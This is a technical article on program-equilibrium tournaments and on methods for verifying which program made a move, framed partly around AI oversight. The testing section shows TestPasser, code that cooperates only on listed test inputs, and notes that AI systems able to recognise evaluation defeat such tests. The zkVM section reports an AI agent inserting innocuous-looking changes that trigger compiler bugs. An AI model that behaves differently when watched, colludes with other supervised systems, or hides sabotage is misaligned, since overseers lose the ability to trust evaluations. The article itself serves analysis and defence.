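Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not settle the question. The stage method gives this answer when searches are unlimited, but when they have budgets, a proof must also show which searches run out. The two programs are mirror images, but an argument from symmetry may fail because the proof system need not treat C and D alike. If it represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a fact about C may have a shorter proof than the matching fact about D.

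Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying a proof system that treats the moves alike. It consists of PA, two extra symbols for C and D, and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

Exchanging C and D throughout a proof now gives another valid proof of the same length, because the statements of PA don't mention the moves and the extra axiom also has a version with C and D exchanged. The proof's references to programs have to change too, since exchanging C and D turns DupocBot's text into CupodBot's. Duclaux and colleagues therefore built program names from the same two symbols.

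The result for the match follows in four steps:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot plays C against it.
2. Exchanging C and D turns this into a proof that DupocBot plays D against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot looks for. The budgets are equal, so either both programs find a proof or neither does.
3. If both found one, DupocBot would play C and CupodBot would play D. But DupocBot would then have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system.
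4. Neither finds a proof, so DupocBot plays D and CupodBot plays C.

DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0 whenever both have the same budget, however small. This is a theorem about this proof system, and a system that treated C and D differently would need another argument.

Duclaux and colleagues also define a PrudentBot with a proof budget, which Critch and colleagues had asked for. With a large budget, it still exploits CooperateBot. Nobody knows whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with a copy of itself. To cooperate, it would have to prove that the other program's search fails, and such a proof may be too long for its budget.

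### Having a computer check the proofs

Errors like the one about DIMCID are easy to make and hard to notice, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the Lean kernel checks every step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

The researchers designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The work took about two months and came to about 159,000 lines, with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions describe the intended programs and games, so people still have to read the ten definitions that matter.

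About 96,000 of the lines prove one fact that the bounded theorem depends on. If a statement has a proof of a given length, the system can also prove that such a proof exists, using a second proof of limited length. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the second proof's length grows in proportion to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs much shorter than the budget.

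The theory determines the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairs among twelve programs, counting each program paired with its own copy. The other nine depend on unsolved questions about the length of proofs. These programs were studied because of AI oversight, where cooperation between supervised systems could be collusion.

Earlier in 2026, A. M. Berns wrote a Lean library called ModalAgents, which covers the programs of Barasz and colleagues. Those programs search for proofs without limit, so the library does not include proof lengths or search budgets.

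### Cooperation between provers and simulators

FairBot can cooperate with programs that work quite differently. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld showed this for the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the move. Let P be the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Then:

1. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
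2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's C.
3. Therefore PA ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ P.
4. FairBot finds the proof, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here. "If I cooperate, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates" follows directly from the second program's text.

PrudentBot needs a small change because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so nobody can prove that it always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, a number that the author chooses. This PrudentBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε = 0.05. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.10 under the standard payoffs, while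 the ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.95.

With ε = 0.05, θ = 0.95 and unlimited proof searches, the programs on the left get these average payoffs against the programs along the top:

| | CliqueBot | ε-grounded FairBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
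| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Entrants who choose among the last three programs don't need to agree on one beforehand. Only CliqueBot fails to cooperate with the others.

### Can anyone afford the search?

The main objection to programs of this kind is their running time, which the table ignores. The simplest search checks every possible string of characters to see whether it is a proof. The sample code of Critch and colleagues uses an alphabet of 100 characters, so there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, strings of ten characters. A computer that checked a billion strings a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Ten characters are too few to prove even that DefectBot defects, and each extra character multiplies the time by 100.

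The ε-grounded FairBot needs much less computation when it meets its own copy, since a match takes about 40 runs with ε = 0.05. When it meets FairBot, it has to run FairBot's search, so it is no faster than its opponent.

Critch and colleagues reply that a DupocBot doesn't have to search for proofs in alphabetical order. The theorem about two DupocBots holds for any search order. If each tries the proof of that theorem first, both finish in a fraction of a second. But the proof has to fit the texts of the two programs, so this works best when their programmers have followed a common standard. For other opponents, Critch and colleagues suggest the methods that existing proof software uses to choose promising steps. In 2022 they conjectured that two DupocBots of this kind could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, and left building them as an open problem.

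A quick search also helps only when a proof exists. No proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, so DupocBot uses its whole search budget before it defects. DupocBot can instead stop searching when time runs short and play D. It still never gets 0, although it may miss a chance to cooperate. Stopping CupodBot early is dangerous because it cooperates when it has found no proof. A program that always defects but is too complicated to analyse in time could exploit it.

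No one knows how large a budget two DupocBots need to cooperate. The bounded theorem guarantees that some threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, then recording the smallest budget at which the programs cooperate.

The other reply is that a referee can determine the outcome without running the programs. Duclaux and colleagues proved all their outcomes this way because running the searches would have been impractical. This answers the objection for programs that people have already analysed, but it doesn't help an entrant whose program must choose a move within ten seconds of reading an unfamiliar opponent. A referee would also need a new proof for each new pair of programs.

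An organiser can avoid both difficulties by accepting only programs that the stage method covers. Each entrant would submit a logical formula, such as "PA proves that my opponent cooperates with me", instead of ordinary code, and the referee would calculate the moves. According to Critch and colleagues, the Haskell program is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of such entries. FairBot and PrudentBot could take part with unlimited proof searches, using very little computation. CliqueBot would be excluded because these formulas can refer only to what programs do, not to their texts.

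## Checking that the published program is the one that plays

Comparing texts, running the opponent and searching for proofs all rely on the opponent's published text, so all three can fail if a different program chooses the opponent's move. For example, CliqueBot would cooperate with an opponent that published an exact copy of CliqueBot's text, and would get 0 if the program that actually played defected.

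### Running the text that opponents read

The simplest safeguard is for the organiser to use a single copy of each entry for everything. The 2013 tournament did this in Scheme, a language in which a program is a list. The organiser passed each entry to its opponent as a list and evaluated the same list to get the entry's move. Entrants emailed one file and could not replace it later.

This rules out plain substitution, but it does not help when the text is incomplete. Suppose an entry is a single instruction that downloads a file from the author's website and runs it. The organiser runs the same text that the opponent read, but the author can change the file between the opponent's simulation and the match. A commenter raised this possibility in 2013 and added that a program could also run on a faster computer elsewhere. Libraries cause a milder form of the problem, because a reader has to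 know which version the organiser has installed.

### Leaving the program nothing but its input

A *pure function* is code whose result depends only on its inputs and which changes nothing else when it runs. An entry that is a pure function of the opponent's text makes the same move against the same text wherever and whenever it runs, whether in a simulation or in the match. Programs that randomise can take a list of random numbers from the organiser as another input.

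The 2013 rules show how hard it is to restrict what programs can do by listing prohibitions. They first forbade opening files. Commenters pointed out that programs could still delete and write files and use the network. The organiser conceded that the rule was too specific and banned all input and output. Another commenter had suggested that the organiser instead list the functions programs may use and have the interpreter, the software that runs the programs, stop with an error at anything else.

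A program needs only a clock to act differently in a simulation. The 2013 entry that waited nine seconds before defecting also contained a timing check that could succeed only if the wait had gone wrong. Its author explained in the discussion of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that the check was meant to fool any opponents that deleted waiting instructions from a program before running it. No opponent did this, so the check never succeeded.

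The call stack, the computer's record of unfinished function calls, can also help a program detect that it is being simulated. The program can call functions inside one another until the stack runs out of room. In a simulation, the opponent's calls already take up some of that room, so the program reaches the limit sooner. Threads, which let a program do several things at once, interfere with the organiser's timing. The 2013 organiser tried to stop slow entries with a timer thread, but in a test it took about 18 seconds to enforce a ten-second limit. Running each match in a new process avoids this problem and prevents programs from leaving anything behind for later matches.

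After the results came out, commenters proposed a stricter language for the next tournament, with no timing, no threads and only a few libraries, such as one for random numbers. One suggested Python, because more people know it, but with side effects and stack inspection removed. Others preferred a restricted Scheme with one way to set variables and one kind of loop.

Someone also asked whether the language should allow only *primitive recursive* functions, where the length of every loop is fixed before it starts, so that all programs would halt. Another commenter objected that entries need to simulate any valid opponent, which is impossible in such a language. This follows from Wärneryd's diagonal argument. If one program could run every other program to the end, an entrant could write the diagonal rule, which contradicts itself when it meets its own copy.

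The objection applies only to simulations without a limit. Even in this narrow language, a program can use a loop of fixed length to simulate its opponent for a limited number of steps, such as a million.

When simulations have step limits, a program might detect that it is in one by measuring how many steps it has left. A LessWrong member had already written a small Scheme dialect for such contests, in which a program can run other code for a stated number of steps. Another member proposed a program that would run trivial code with an allowance of 9,999 steps to see whether it had that many left. The dialect's author replied that a program can find its limit only by running out of steps, and a program that has run out cannot make a move. A larger budget can therefore turn an unfinished run into a C or a D but can never turn a C into a D, so an opponent that treats unfinished simulations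 as defections is safe from this trick.

A fixed language should also forbid programs from redefining its basic functions. One 2013 entrant announced that his program would look for opponents whose text began with a visible condition for cooperating. Another responded with a program that opens with "if 1 equals 1, cooperate" but redefines "equals" to always return false. The first entrant had foreseen this, and his program expanded every text before reading it. A program without this step would have classified the opponent as an unconditional cooperator.

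Purity guarantees that the text determines the move, but not that a reader can work out the move from the text. For example, the same discussion included a design for a program whose text never mentions defection. The program would run its opponent against a few simple programs, save any answer other than C, and play that answer later.

### Fixing the entries before anyone sees them

In 2013 the players had to trust the organiser not to show one entrant's program to another. A *hash function* removes the need for this. It turns a text of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. The entrants proceed as follows:

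1. Each entrant combines the program with the name of the contest, the entrant's own name and a long random string, and publishes the hash of the whole before the deadline.
2. After the deadline, all entrants publish what they hashed.
3. Anyone can recompute the hashes. If an entrant has changed a single character, the hash no longer matches.

The random string prevents an opponent from guessing the program and confirming the guess by hashing it. Without the string, an opponent could identify a well-known version of CliqueBot this way. A participant in the 2013 discussion published the odds at which he would bet on his own program as a hash of two percentages and a password. If he had left out the password, a reader could have found his odds by hashing every pair of whole percentages, about 10,000 in all. He used the hash function SHA-1, which is no longer suitable because researchers have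 since constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An entrant with two programs that share a hash could publish the hash, wait, and reveal the better program.

Hashes do not stop an entrant from refusing to reveal a program. Suppose an entrant who submitted a FairBot sees that most opponents are unconditional cooperators. If the organiser treats missing entries as programs that always defect, the entrant can claim to have lost the file and get 3 from each cooperator instead of 2. It is safer for the organiser to remove the entry and keep the entrant's deposit.

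The organiser also has to decide whether entrants may replace their hashes before the deadline. If they may not, a player can publish their program's text early and prove that it is the real entry. This would have let "wubbles" back up the 2013 announcement, and it would let player 2 commit to the unequal program described earlier. If replacement is allowed, a player who publishes early could still switch programs, so neither player can use early publication to force the other's choice.

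A *digital signature* shows who sent an entry. The sender makes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But a signature covers only the words of the message. In the 2013 prize offer, a LessWrong member signed a promise of half a bitcoin, then worth about $50, to "the winner", without naming the tournament. Another member pointed out that anyone could copy the signed message into a different competition. The donor replied that the signature contained a date, which ruled out later contests, but accepted that copying would work with contests already running. A signed entry should therefore name the contest and the round as well as the program's hash. Otherwise an opponent could resubmit a program that its author wrote for different rules.

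The random numbers need the same protection. An organiser who chooses them freely could rerun a tournament until a friend's program won. Commenters in 2013 suggested deriving them from the first Bitcoin block after the deadline, or from lottery results, football scores and weather reports, with everyone agreeing beforehand which ones to use.

### When players run their own programs

Sometimes there is no organiser to run the entries, and each player announces the move that its own program made. If the programs are pure and their texts and inputs are public, each player can check the other's announced move by running the other's program. More elaborate methods are useful when a program is too slow to rerun, when it uses information that its author wants to keep secret, or when a move takes effect immediately, for example by transferring money.

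Any method has to establish which input the program received as well as which program ran. A player could run its published FairBot on the text of a program that always defects, instead of its opponent's program, get the move D, and truthfully report that FairBot produced it.

Private random numbers create a similar loophole. In the unequal equilibrium from earlier, player 1 always cooperates and player 2's program cooperates with probability 0.6. If player 2 can rerun the program with new random numbers until it plays D, player 2 gets 3 instead of an average of 2.4, and player 1 gets 0 instead of an average of 1.2. Each of those runs is a correct run of the published program. The players can prevent this by fixing the random numbers before the match, with a hash or a public source.

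### Compilers and reproducible builds

Many programs are written in source code that people can read, which a *compiler* then translates into a binary, the instructions a processor carries out. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why reading the source may not be enough to check a program.

Suppose someone alters a compiler in two ways. When it compiles a chosen program, it adds a hidden instruction. When it compiles its own source, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The person then deletes the alterations from the source, but the compiler's binary still passes them on to every version of itself that it compiles. If the chosen program is CliqueBot and the hidden instruction is "play D", an inspector who reads the source of both CliqueBot and the compiler finds nothing wrong. The second alteration uses the same kind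 of self-reproduction as a quine, and Oesterheld cites Thompson's lecture as a source on self-reproducing programs.

A *reproducible build* lets other people check the translation from source code to binary. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that several independent people can then agree on the correct result and treat any other version as suspect. If a player published CliqueBot's source along with a binary that always defects, the first person to rebuild the program from that source would catch the mismatch.

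Builds of the same source code often differ for innocent reasons, mainly because compilers write the time or the name of a folder into the binary. But the method now works on a large scale. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reported that volunteers could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in the coming release of Debian, a version of Linux. In May 2026 Debian's release team began to block new packages that cannot be reproduced, although Gevers (2026), in the message *Re* to Debian's developers, expected some exceptions. A tournament entry is usually far smaller than a Debian package, so its author should have little trouble making it reproducible.

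Reproducible builds let others detect when a player has tampered with its own binary. But if everyone who rebuilds the program uses Thompson's altered compiler, they all get the same altered binary, and comparing builds does not reveal the change. Reproducible builds also do not show which binary a player runs on its own computer.

In some contests, an entrant might let opponents run a program but not read its source. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* describes a protocol for suppliers and customers in that position. A checker that both sides trust examines the source, compiles it, and signs the binary together with a report for the customer. Before passing these on, the supplier repeats the check and the compilation to make sure the checker has not leaked anything. The customer never sees the source, but knows that the binary came from the version the checker examined.

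### Hardware attestation

With *hardware attestation*, a processor certifies which program it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each processor. The processor loads the program into memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and computes the program's hash. It then uses its key to sign a report containing this hash, the input, the move and a fresh random number from the opponent. The random number stops the player from reusing an old report. The opponent checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of a reproducible build of the published program.

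Attestation closes the gap that reproducible builds leave, because the attestation report concerns the binary that ran. Attestation can also cover compilation, if a machine signs a statement that it produced a given binary from a given source. The Reproducible Builds report for May 2026 included Kettle, a project for attested builds.

The method is practical today, because cloud companies rent out suitable machines and the programs run at close to normal speed. But the players have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key, which researchers have done with Intel processors more than once. A player who owns the machine can attach equipment to it and take as long as needed to extract the key, so the players are better off renting a machine that neither of them can touch.

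### Public smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, treat such contracts as a way for players to commit themselves in a game played once. Nobody can change a contract once it is on the blockchain, so the commitment is as secure as the network. The contract can also hold a deposit and pay it out without further approval from its author.

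*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) adds that the contents of contracts are public on most blockchains, so contracts can in principle analyse each other. A contract that accepts only one exact counterpart, as CliqueBot does, avoids the limits that Rice's theorem places on testing behaviour.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a simpler system in which a contract responds to the other players' moves instead of their programs. Each player submits a rule and a deposit. A coordinating contract looks for a combination of moves that satisfies all the rules, makes the payments, and returns what is left. With two players and two moves, the four possible rules are the same as those in the table of coherent outcomes.

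An imitator and an opposer still have no coherent outcome in this system. Gudmundsson and Hougaard mention that a coherent outcome always exists if the moves have an order, such as investing less or more, and no player's rule responds to a higher move with a lower one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with C as the higher move, this restriction excludes only the opposer.

Blockchains also create a problem because players cannot be sure of submitting their contracts simultaneously. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) reports that the first player to deploy a contract generally has an advantage, and that the network decides the order, sometimes unpredictably. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows that a game with one contract is equivalent to a game in which one player commits first and the other responds. The author of the unequal program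 would want to be that first player. Players can reduce the advantage by publishing hashes of their contracts before anyone deploys one, with a penalty for anyone who then fails to deploy.

A contract's text can be incomplete too. Some contracts pass every request on to a second contract, which the owner can swap for another, much as a program can download its strategy from a website. Opponents should reject such contracts. Users also pay a fee for each computing step, so contracts suit text comparison much better than long simulations or proof searches.

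### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A player could use one to show that a program with a published identifier produced the move D from a particular input. The usual tool is a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, which works for programs in ordinary languages:

1. The player compiles the program and publishes an identifier computed from the binary.
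2. The zkVM runs the binary on the opponent's text and records every step in a table, including the contents of memory.
3. It converts the table into equations that all hold only if each step follows the processor's rules. For an instruction that adds two numbers, as *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains, the result must equal their sum, with any multiple of 2³² removed.
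4. The zkVM produces a short proof that the equations hold. The opponent checks it against the identifier, the input and the announced move, without running the program.

Checking a proof normally takes much less work than rerunning the program. This would suit FairBot and similar programs, since one player could run a long search and the other could confirm the result quickly. Most of the computation goes into producing the proof, and it grows with the number of instructions. A zkVM also has no operating system, so a program inside it has no files or clock to read.

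The players no longer have to trust each other's computers, but they do have to trust the zkVM. *SoK* (2026) lists what must be correct, including the equations, the cryptography and the method of combining proofs of separate parts of a run. According to *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026), a bug in proof software let someone forge a withdrawal of about $1.9 million from a payment system called Payy in September 2026, even though Payy's developers had written their own part correctly.

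Thompson's problem can also arise without anyone altering the compiler. A zkVM proves what the binary did, so if a compiler bug gives the binary a different meaning from the source, the zkVM produces a valid proof of the wrong computation. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known bugs of this kind and tried them on two zkVMs. On SP1, 48 of the bugs led to a wrong result, and on Jolt, 46 did.

Such bugs rarely affect a program by accident, but an attacker can trigger them deliberately. The researchers compiled 13 existing programs with faulty and corrected compilers and found no difference in results on any input they tried. But an AI agent wrote harmless-looking changes that triggered a known bug in 11 of 20 projects, at a cost of about $40 per project. In four cases the program gave a wrong result, and in eight it failed on a valid input. One change made a photo editor return the original picture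 when the user asked for a darker one, even though the editor's source code was correct.

A tournament entrant is in a better position than that agent, because the entrant writes the whole program and does not have to hide a change in somebody else's. With a suitable compiler bug, the source could cooperate while the binary defected, and the zkVM would prove that the binary had run correctly. Tan and colleagues recommend that projects keep track of the compiler's known bugs and treat it as something they have to trust. The players could also give their programs the opponent's binary to read instead of its source, since the binary is what runs, but it is much harder to analyse.

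### Testing how a program behaves

An organiser might keep the programs secret and publish only how they behave in tests. Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem that limits what this can achieve. In their model, a program receives an *observation* instead of the opponent's text, and several possible opponents may fit the same observation.

A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program p the player might submit, every observation o that p might receive, and every move x, another program q gives the opponent the same observation as p does and plays x when it receives o. The player can therefore change its move in the match without changing what the opponent sees.

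The theorem concerns *pure* equilibria, in which players do not randomise. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only (D, D) remains. The proof is short:

1. Take any pure program equilibrium, and let a₁ and a₂ be the moves that the two programs make.
2. Let x be player 1's best reply to a₂ in the base game. By assumption, player 1 has a program q that plays x in this match and looks the same to player 2's program as the original did.
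3. Player 2's program receives the same observation as before, so it still plays a₂. By switching to q, player 1 would get the payoff for x against a₂.
4. In an equilibrium this switch cannot be an improvement, so a₁ was already a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to player 2, and (a₁, a₂) is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
5. Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is still a program equilibrium, with programs that ignore their input.

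Suppose the organiser publishes a list of 20 test inputs, runs every entry on them, and gives each program a record of its opponent's 20 moves. An entrant can submit this:

```
TestPasser(input):
    if input is on the test list: play C
    else: play D
```

TestPasser has the same perfect record as a program that always cooperates. If its input in the match is not on the list, it defects, and an opponent that cooperated because of the record gets 0. A longer list does not help, because the entrant can read that too.

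Testing works if programs cannot tell a test from the match. In the smallest example, the organiser gives each program the single test input "C" and records its answer. In the match, each program receives only the opponent's recorded answer. There are four possible programs, and they do as follows against an imitator:

| Program | Answer in the test | Moves, with the imitator's second | Payoff to the program |
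|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | C | C, C | 2 |
| Always cooperate | C | C, C | 2 |
| Always defect | D | D, D | 1 |
| Opposer | D | D, D | 1 |

Two imitators are in equilibrium here. The imitator's own record is C, so its opponent receives the same input in the match as in the test and has to give the same answer. If the organiser labels the inputs "test" and "match", a program can answer C in the test and play D in the match, which earns it 3 against an imitator. Either player can then deviate without being detected, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI developers face the same problem when a system can recognise that it is being evaluated.

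An organiser can improve on a published list of test inputs by choosing inputs at random, after the entries are fixed, from the kinds that occur in matches. This catches programs that misbehave often. If a program defects improperly on 5% of inputs, 20 random tests miss it 36% of the time, and 100 tests miss it less than 1% of the time. But a program that misbehaves against only one opponent will pass almost any random test.

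Duclaux and colleagues also examined how much information programs need about each other, using eight programs and varying how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity each observation removed. A program cooperated if its opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with, and a caution setting fixed the required probability. With observations that reflected the programs' behaviour and a required probability of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the observations removed 47% of the uncertainty, but full cooperation became possible at 48%. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

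These thresholds are probably too optimistic for an open tournament. The players could choose only from the eight programs, whereas a real entrant can write a new program to match whatever the organiser observes.

### What each method leaves open

| Method | Fault it excludes | Fault it leaves | Whom or what the players must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the text that opponents read | Substituting another program | Text that depends on outside files or code | The organiser |
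| Pure functions in a small language | Acting differently in a simulation or on another day | Text that misleads its readers | The organiser's interpreter |
| Published hashes | Changing an entry after seeing the others | Refusing to reveal an entry | The hash function |
| Signatures that name the contest | Forging an entry or reusing an old one | Use of a stolen key | The owner's care with the key |
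| Rerunning public programs | Announcing a false move | Programs that are slow or use secret inputs | Nobody, if players run the programs themselves |
| Reproducible builds | A binary that does not match its source | An altered compiler, or another binary on the player's machine | The compiler |
| Hardware attestation | Running another binary | Extracted keys | The processor's manufacturer |
| Smart contracts | Changing or withdrawing a program | An advantage for whoever deploys first | The blockchain network |
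| Zero-knowledge proofs | A move that the binary did not produce | Compiler bugs | The zkVM and the compiler |
| Tests on a published list | Bad behaviour on the listed inputs | Bad behaviour on all other inputs | The tester, and the program's inability to recognise a test |

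## Checking that a program does what its author says, and what no language can check

Attestation, reproducible builds and zero-knowledge proofs help establish which program made a move, but not whether its author described it correctly. An entrant can publish the exact program they submit but describe it falsely. Opponents who rely on the description because the program's text is long or tangled can lose as much as if the entrant had submitted a different program from the one published.

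### Halting, compatibility and truth

An organiser might want the tournament's language to guarantee three things:

- *Halting*: every program makes a move against every opponent.
- *Compatibility*: whichever two players meet, some pair of moves satisfies both of their declared rules.
- *Truth*: in every match, a program's move satisfies its author's declared rule.

Duclaux and colleagues define a program game to allow only sets of programs in which each program, when run on the text of any other, halts and returns a move. Languages without circular rules provide this compatibility, but a tournament that uses such a language can still accept false declarations of strategy.

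Suppose Row publishes a long program, describes it as a version of CliqueBot, and invites Column to submit the same text. Both players declare "I cooperate if our texts match, and otherwise I defect". The language has no loops, so both programs halt, and (C, C) satisfies both declarations. But one line deep in the text makes the program defect whenever it plays as player 1. Row is player 1, so Row defects while Column cooperates, and Row gets 3 and Column gets 0.

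If both programs halt with a move, and each move satisfies its author's rule, then the two rules are compatible, because that pair of moves satisfies both. An organiser who could verify that programs halt and that their declared rules are true would therefore not need a separate ban on contradictory rules. Verifying truth alone would be of little use, because "I never defect" is true of a program that runs forever and never makes a move.

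### Rice's theorem

Suppose an organiser had a checker that could read any program in a general-purpose language and always answer correctly whether it cooperates with CooperateBot. An entrant could copy the checker into a program:

```
Defier(opponent_text):
    if checker(my_text) = "cooperates with CooperateBot": play D
    else: play C
```

If the checker reports that Defier cooperates with CooperateBot, Defier defects against everyone. If it reports that Defier does not cooperate with it, Defier cooperates with everyone. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

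Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. It covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, where "behaviour" means the move, if any, that the program makes on each input. The proof uses the same trick:

1. Suppose a checker always answers correctly whether a program has the property. Let A be a program that has it and B one that lacks it.
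2. Write a program q that runs the checker on q's own text. If the answer is "has the property", q does whatever B would do with the same input. Otherwise q does whatever A would do.
3. If the checker answers "has the property", q behaves exactly like B and lacks it. If the checker answers "lacks the property", q behaves exactly like A and has it.
4. The checker is therefore wrong about q.

The theorem rules out a checker that classifies *every* program correctly. A checker can still classify many programs correctly and return "unknown" for the rest. It can also test features of a program's text, such as its length or whether it matches a known version of CliqueBot, because the theorem applies only to properties of behaviour.

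Despite the theorem, an organiser can also check a declaration in a single match by running both programs with a time limit and comparing their moves with the declared rules. This exposes a false declaration only after the match, and only if the opponent's moves led the program to break its declared rules. Such checks cannot confirm a declaration like "I cooperate with everyone who cooperates with me", because it also covers opponents that nobody has written yet.

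If the tournament limits both the length of program texts and their running time, the organiser could in principle try every possible opponent. But with an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters.

Guaranteeing that every entry halts does not solve the problem either. For any program M, one can write an entry that counts the characters in its opponent's text, runs M for that many steps, and plays D if M has finished and C if it has not. This entry always halts, and it can be written even in a language where the number of repetitions of every loop is set before the loop starts. Opponents' texts can be any length, so the entry cooperates with all opponents if and only if M never finishes. A checker that could always determine whether such entries cooperate with everyone could therefore determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s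 that no program can do that.

### Weaker languages

One way round Rice's theorem is to use a language in which the question is decidable, such as the decision trees of van der Hoek and colleagues. These trees suit *model checking*, in which software tests whether a logical formula holds in a finite diagram of everything a system can do.

The logical formulas for which the stage method works are another such language. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program in this language cannot treat two opponents differently if PA proves that the two make the same move against everyone. This rules out tricks that depend on an opponent's exact text. Their example JustBot cooperates with any program that PA proves will cooperate with *FairBot*. In a general-purpose language, an opponent can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot's exact text. JustBot then finds its proof and cooperates, but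 the opponent defects because JustBot's text is different, and JustBot gets 0. In the restricted language, JustBot is as safe as FairBot because no opponent can treat them differently.

The restriction can prevent mutual cooperation with programs that are slow to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of cautious FairBots that wait for K stages of the calculation before they can cooperate. Any program in the language that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with these FairBots once K is large enough.

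A *type system* gives authors more freedom. A type is a label that records what code takes in and what it returns, and the compiler rejects code whose labels do not fit together. In Haskell, a function that reads a file or a clock has a different type from one that only calculates, so an organiser can require entries to have the type of a function that only calculates. The organiser also has to switch off the few features that let programmers evade this distinction. Coq and Agda, languages that mathematicians use to write proofs, also require functions to halt. A function may call itself only if the compiler can verify that its input shrinks each time, or if the author proves that the process ends.

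Compilers of this kind reject some programs that do halt in practice. For example, they reject the ε-grounded FairBot, which halts with probability 1 against a copy of itself, because it runs whatever program it meets and no input shrinks from one run to the next. Duclaux and colleagues had the same difficulty when they described simulation-based programs in Lean. They solved it by giving each calculation a fixed amount of "fuel" and defining a program's move as the one it returns when it has enough.

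### Making the author supply a proof

Rice's theorem is an obstacle for a checker that has to find out by itself whether a declaration is true, but not for one that only verifies a proof the program's author has already found. The sample code of Critch and colleagues has separate functions for finding and verifying proofs, and only the search takes exponential time.

George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*. In an early application, an operating system accepted small network-traffic filters from untrusted authors. Each filter came with a proof that it read only the memory it was allowed to, and the system checked the proof before running the filter. In a tournament, the organiser would publish a proof system and a list of facts about the programming language. Each entrant would submit a program, a declaration written as a formula, and a proof that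 the formula is true of the program. The organiser's checker would verify every step of the proof and reject the entry if any failed.

In a *dependently typed* language, such as Coq, Agda or Lean, the program and the proof can be one object. Types in these languages can refer to particular values, so the organiser can require a function that returns a move together with a proof that the move satisfies the declared rule. An entry without a valid proof does not compile.

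The following program is simple enough to prove by hand:

```
TimedImitator(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text = my_text: play C
    run opponent_text on my_text for at most 1,000,000 steps
    if the run returned C: play C
    otherwise: play D
```

Its author makes two declarations:

- *Safety*: "If I play C, my opponent plays C."
- *Reciprocity*: "If my opponent's program returns C against my text within a million steps, I play C."

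The organiser supplies three facts. Entries are pure functions and use no random numbers. The instruction `run` reproduces a program's steps exactly. The match limit is ten million steps, which leaves TimedImitator time to finish. The proof of safety is then:

1. TimedImitator plays C on only two of its lines.
2. If it plays C on the first of them, the two texts are the same. The opponent is then the same program reading the same text, so it also finds a match and plays C.
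3. If it plays C on the other line, the opponent's program returned C in the run. It receives the same text in the match and is a pure function, so it returns C there too.

Reciprocity is easier to check. If the texts match, TimedImitator plays C. If they differ, it runs the opponent for up to a million steps and plays C if that run returns C. The program also halts, because this run is its only long calculation and has a fixed limit.

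Both declarations are necessary. DefectBot also satisfies safety, since it never plays C, so safety alone gives an opponent no reason to expect cooperation. Together the declarations imply that TimedImitator makes the same move as any opponent that answers within a million steps.

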